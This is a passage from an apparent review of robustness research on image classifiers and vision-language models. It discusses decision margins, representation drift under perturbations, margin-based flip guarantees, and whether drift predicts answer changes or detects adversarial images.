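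Suppose the margins for a picture and five increasingly noisy versions are 3.0, 2.3, 1.7, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4. A flip count stays at zero until the last version. After two steps, though, the margin has fallen by 1.3, or 0.65 per step. At that rate it would reach zero between the fourth and fifth steps, so someone watching the margin could have expected the flip.

Wani and colleagues show margins falling in this way for individual pictures as they add noise or remove fine or coarse detail. These examples don't measure how often a falling margin leads to a flip. The method also needs an input change that can be made gradually. Text on a picture is either there or not, so a single overlay can take the margin from 3 to −1 without warning.

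*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* reports a broader test on French texts, in which each heavily altered version includes all the changes in the lightly altered one. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, light changes lowered accuracy from 80.65% to 80.48%, too little to distinguish from chance, but its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, worsened significantly from 0.276 to 0.283. Heavier changes lowered accuracy further, to 79.97%. The paper also describes one question that a 14-billion-parameter model still answered correctly after light changes, though with a different probability, but got wrong after heavier ones.

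Kalita and Singh used the margin to warn of possible flips, with a known limit on the error rate. They first applied six mild perturbations to 1,000 unlabelled images and recorded, for each image, √2 times the largest movement of its scores. By their inequality, none of the six can flip the answer for an image whose margin is larger than this value. They then set a threshold at or above about 95% of the recorded values. A new image passes if its margin is above the threshold, so it doesn't need to be perturbed. If it comes from the same source as the first 1,000, the probability that it passes and its answer then flips is at most 5%.

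The guarantee held in all 84 runs, and the highest share of images that passed and flipped was 0.3%. However, few images may pass. On average 23% did, but for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 it was only 1.2%. The classifiers were right on 98.9% of the images that passed, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The experiments used image classifiers and mild changes, so the thresholds don't carry over to vision-language models or to text overlays, although the procedure could be used there with new measurements.

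Because models differ in calibration, margins are best compared within one model.

### Movement that doesn't affect the decision

Wani and colleagues consider drift in a model's internal state a concern even when the answer stays the same, because another perturbation might change the answer. They distinguish a robust model, whose internal state stays stable, from one that drifts but happens to keep its answer.

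The main objection is that a representation can move a long way in directions that have nothing to do with the decision. If the model computes each option's score by multiplying the hidden state h by a list of weights w, a movement Δh changes the margin between options A and B by

change in margin = (w_A − w_B) · Δh.

Only the part of the movement along w_A − w_B changes the margin between answers A and B. *FLIP* (2026) uses the same algebra to find which adjustments to a vision-language model's last layer widen a margin.

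A state with two numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose the state is (0.1, 5) and the margin is its first number. Moving the state to (−0.1, 5) flips the answer, although the cosine distance is only 0.0008. Moving it to (0.1, 0.1) instead leaves the margin unchanged, although the distance is 0.28, about 350 times as large. The answer may therefore flip with hardly any drift, and drift that doesn't flip the answer may be harmless.

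Real models have also learned to use other directions in their representations for other purposes. In POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "No" to nearly every question when given a blank image. Where it had wrongly reported an object in the clean picture, perturbations tended to move its decision towards this default. The perturbations removed some errors but also made the model miss objects that were there. The size of the drift would not distinguish these two outcomes.

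*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) bases a repair method on the idea that only some directions in the hidden state matter to the answer. The method compares the hidden states for original pictures with those for altered versions that flipped the answer, and extracts a small set of directions from the differences. On new pictures, it uses the margin to determine when to weaken the part of the hidden state along those directions, and leaves the rest free to move.

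The objection doesn't apply when other programs also use the representation, because the representation is then part of the model's output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses simple linear networks whose internal representations can change without changing what the network computes. In that study the weights change rather than the input, but a second program trained to read the original representation soon loses accuracy as the representation drifts. An image search that compares representations could likewise return different pictures after a small shift, even if a classifier would give all those pictures the same label.

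Wani and colleagues measure drift only at the last layer and call their analysis diagnostic rather than mechanistic. They don't identify where in the model the drift begins or show that it causes answers to flip. An experiment that reversed the drift and checked whether the original answer returned would give stronger evidence about the cause.

### Whether drift predicts failure

Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, directly compared drift, meaning how far a picture's representation moves, with changes in a decision. The study used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, on 2,000 road scenes. The hazard score is the picture's similarity to the best-matching caption about a danger, such as a pedestrian crossing, minus its similarity to the best-matching caption about a safe road, and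 a score above zero means a hazard. Richards applied seven kinds of damage to the pictures at five levels and recorded the drift and the change in hazard score.

| Damage | Spearman, drift and score change | Flips | New hazard verdicts | Lost hazard verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 5.9% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 4.2% | 20.1% |
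| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Covering part of the picture | 0.27 | 17.8% | 15.3% | 2.5% |

Drift is related to whether the model changes its answer, but how closely depends on the type of damage. Motion blur changed far more answers than its drift would suggest. The correlations also combine mild and severe damage. Since more severe damage increases both drift and the number of changed answers, the correlations may be weaker among images damaged to the same degree. At the highest severity levels, up to 60% of the image was covered, so a changed answer may have been reasonable.

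Richards's data also show that little of the movement affected the decision. The hazard score can change by at most the drift times a constant that depends on the captions. He estimates this constant at 0.70 to 1.10, but the largest changes he observed were about 0.05 to 0.07 times the drift. So even in the most extreme cases, at most about a tenth of the movement was along the direction that separates the dangerous caption from the safe one. This holds when the best-matching captions stay the same, but under heavy blur they often changed.

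These correlations compare drift and decisions under the same damage, but to serve as a warning, drift would have to predict something not yet observed. Kalita and Singh ran the closest test. They grouped images with similar margins and asked whether those whose scores moved more under mild perturbations were more likely to be misclassified. The AUROC, which here is the probability that the score of a randomly chosen wrong prediction moved more than that of a randomly chosen right one, was 0.515. Guessing would give 0.5, so the movement added almost no information beyond the margin.

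Representation drift was much more useful for detecting attacks, which push a network into a confident wrong answer. Kalita and Singh applied the six mild perturbations to clean and attacked images and measured how far the representation moved in the layer just before the final scores. This drift separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94. The network's confidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.37 for the weakest attack and 0.02 for the strongest, because the network was more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. These attackers did not know about the detector. When other attackers deliberately kept their images stable under the perturbations, a related score based on the network's outputs fell below chance, although few of those attacks still changed the prediction.

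Two other methods get useful signals from the internal state without measuring how far it drifts when the input changes. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) pushes a language model's last hidden state in the direction that makes the chosen token less likely, then trains a small network to estimate from the effects of the push whether the answer is correct. This avoids the main objection to cosine distance, because the push follows a direction that matters for the decision. *Understanding Consistency Through Internal Representations in Large Vision-Language Models* predicts from a single run whether a model will answer consistently when the input is reworded or restyled. Because it uses output scores as well as hidden states, some of its success may come from the margin.

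No one seems to have published a test that would settle whether drift in a vision-language model's representations helps predict later answer changes once the margin is known. Such a test would take pictures whose answers stayed the same under one perturbation, record their drift and remaining margin, and then apply a different perturbation. Drift would add predictive information if the answers changed more often for pictures with more drift than for others with the same margin.
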